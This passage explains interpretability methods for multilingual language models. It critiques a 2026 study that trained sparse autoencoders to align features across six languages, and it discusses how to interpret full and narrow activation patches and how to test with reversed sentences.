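*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) directly compares similarity scores with interventions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries in this study had 8,192 to 12,288 features, and each hidden state could use at most 128 of them. Bogdanov and Huang trained two autoencoders for each layer. One learned only to reconstruct hidden states, and the other also learned to use similar features for the same maths problem in different languages.

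The data came from five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which solved grade-school problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. To test interchangeability, the researchers found the features that were active in both languages, replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. They then measured the change in next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. They subtracted the effect of swaps within one language and divided the result by the number of features swapped.

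The extra training raised CKA and the overlap in active features at nearly every layer, but interchangeability by this measure improved at only half of the layers.

| Model | Layers tested | Gain in CKA | Layers with less disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 0.19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.23 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 20 | 0.24 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 | 0.33 | 0 |

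Only the features used to describe the language models' hidden states changed, so Llama represented the six languages exactly as before, even though it had the largest gain in CKA. When CKA is computed on learned features, the similarity may come from the features rather than the model.

Dividing by the number of features also makes some of the improvements look better than they are. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, disruption per feature fell from 0.0170 to 0.0109, but the number of shared features rose from about 21 to 52, so total disruption rose from 0.36 to 0.57. The same is true of 6 of the 25 Qwen layers. In Llama, the total rose or stayed about level in the five deepest layers, which account for five of its seven improvements. The total isn't a neutral measure either, because swapping more features gives more opportunity for disruption. The safest evidence is from the other 19 Qwen layers,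 where total disruption fell even though more features were swapped.

Bogdanov and Huang ran two controls at seven representative layers for both autoencoders. They swapped in feature values from a different problem in one, and shuffled the values among the shared features in the other. Swapping in values from the same problem was less disruptive than the controls in 25 of 28 comparisons, so the values usually depend on the problem.

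One of the exceptions was Gemma with the ordinary autoencoder. Any two languages shared 87 to 96% of their features, but about 90% of the features were active whatever the problem was, so values from a different problem were no more disruptive than values from the same one (0.0081 against 0.0088). Exchanging the values between languages also changed the most probable next token in 18 to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Feature overlap doesn't measure how strongly each language uses a feature, and this can differ greatly between languages.

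The study covers only problems that a model solved in all six languages, which left 60 of 250 for Llama. The most consistently shared features clustered around the step from reasoning to answer. Some responded to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, others to the verb that introduces the result. So even the good results for Qwen may reflect how a solution is laid out more than the arithmetic.

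### Narrow patches and single words

Patching a whole vector can succeed because of a very small part of it. In the version of the first section's drawing where the later layers use only the horizontal coordinate, replacing a French dot with its English counterpart would not change the output, even though the two languages' dots differ in both position and pattern. Similarly, a choice between A and B may depend on a single direction among thousands.

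Researchers can test for this by splitting the patch. If *h*_E and *h*_F are the English and French hidden states, and *w* is a direction of length 1 that they have fitted on other examples, the narrow patch is

$$h'=h_F+\big((h_E-h_F)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

This narrow patch changes the French vector only along *w*. The complementary patch inserts the English vector but keeps the French value along *w*. If the narrow patch works as well as the full one and the complementary patch has no effect, the experiment shows that English and French share the use of one direction, but it does not test the rest of the vector.

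A failed patch is just as hard to interpret, because the unpatched tokens still contain the original French text and later layers can use it. Körner and colleagues saw signs of such interference when they took the inserted vector from a prompt in the same two languages as the prompt being patched. This ruled out a difference between languages as the cause, but accuracy was still no better than in ordinary translation and sometimes lower.

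Success with single words also may not extend to sentences. A noun's last token can hold the whole concept, so researchers have an obvious place to patch. A sentence's content is spread over many tokens, and much of its meaning is in the relations between words. "The bank criticised the minister" and "The minister criticised the bank" contain the same concepts, so moving each concept separately into French would not show that the languages also share a representation of who criticised whom.

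Reversed sentences would test that well. The researcher could take a hidden state from each of the two English sentences in turn and insert it into a French prompt that asks who did the criticising but doesn't give the answer. If the French answer changes from "la banque" to "le ministre" when the roles change, the inserted vector must carry the relation in a form that the model can use in French.
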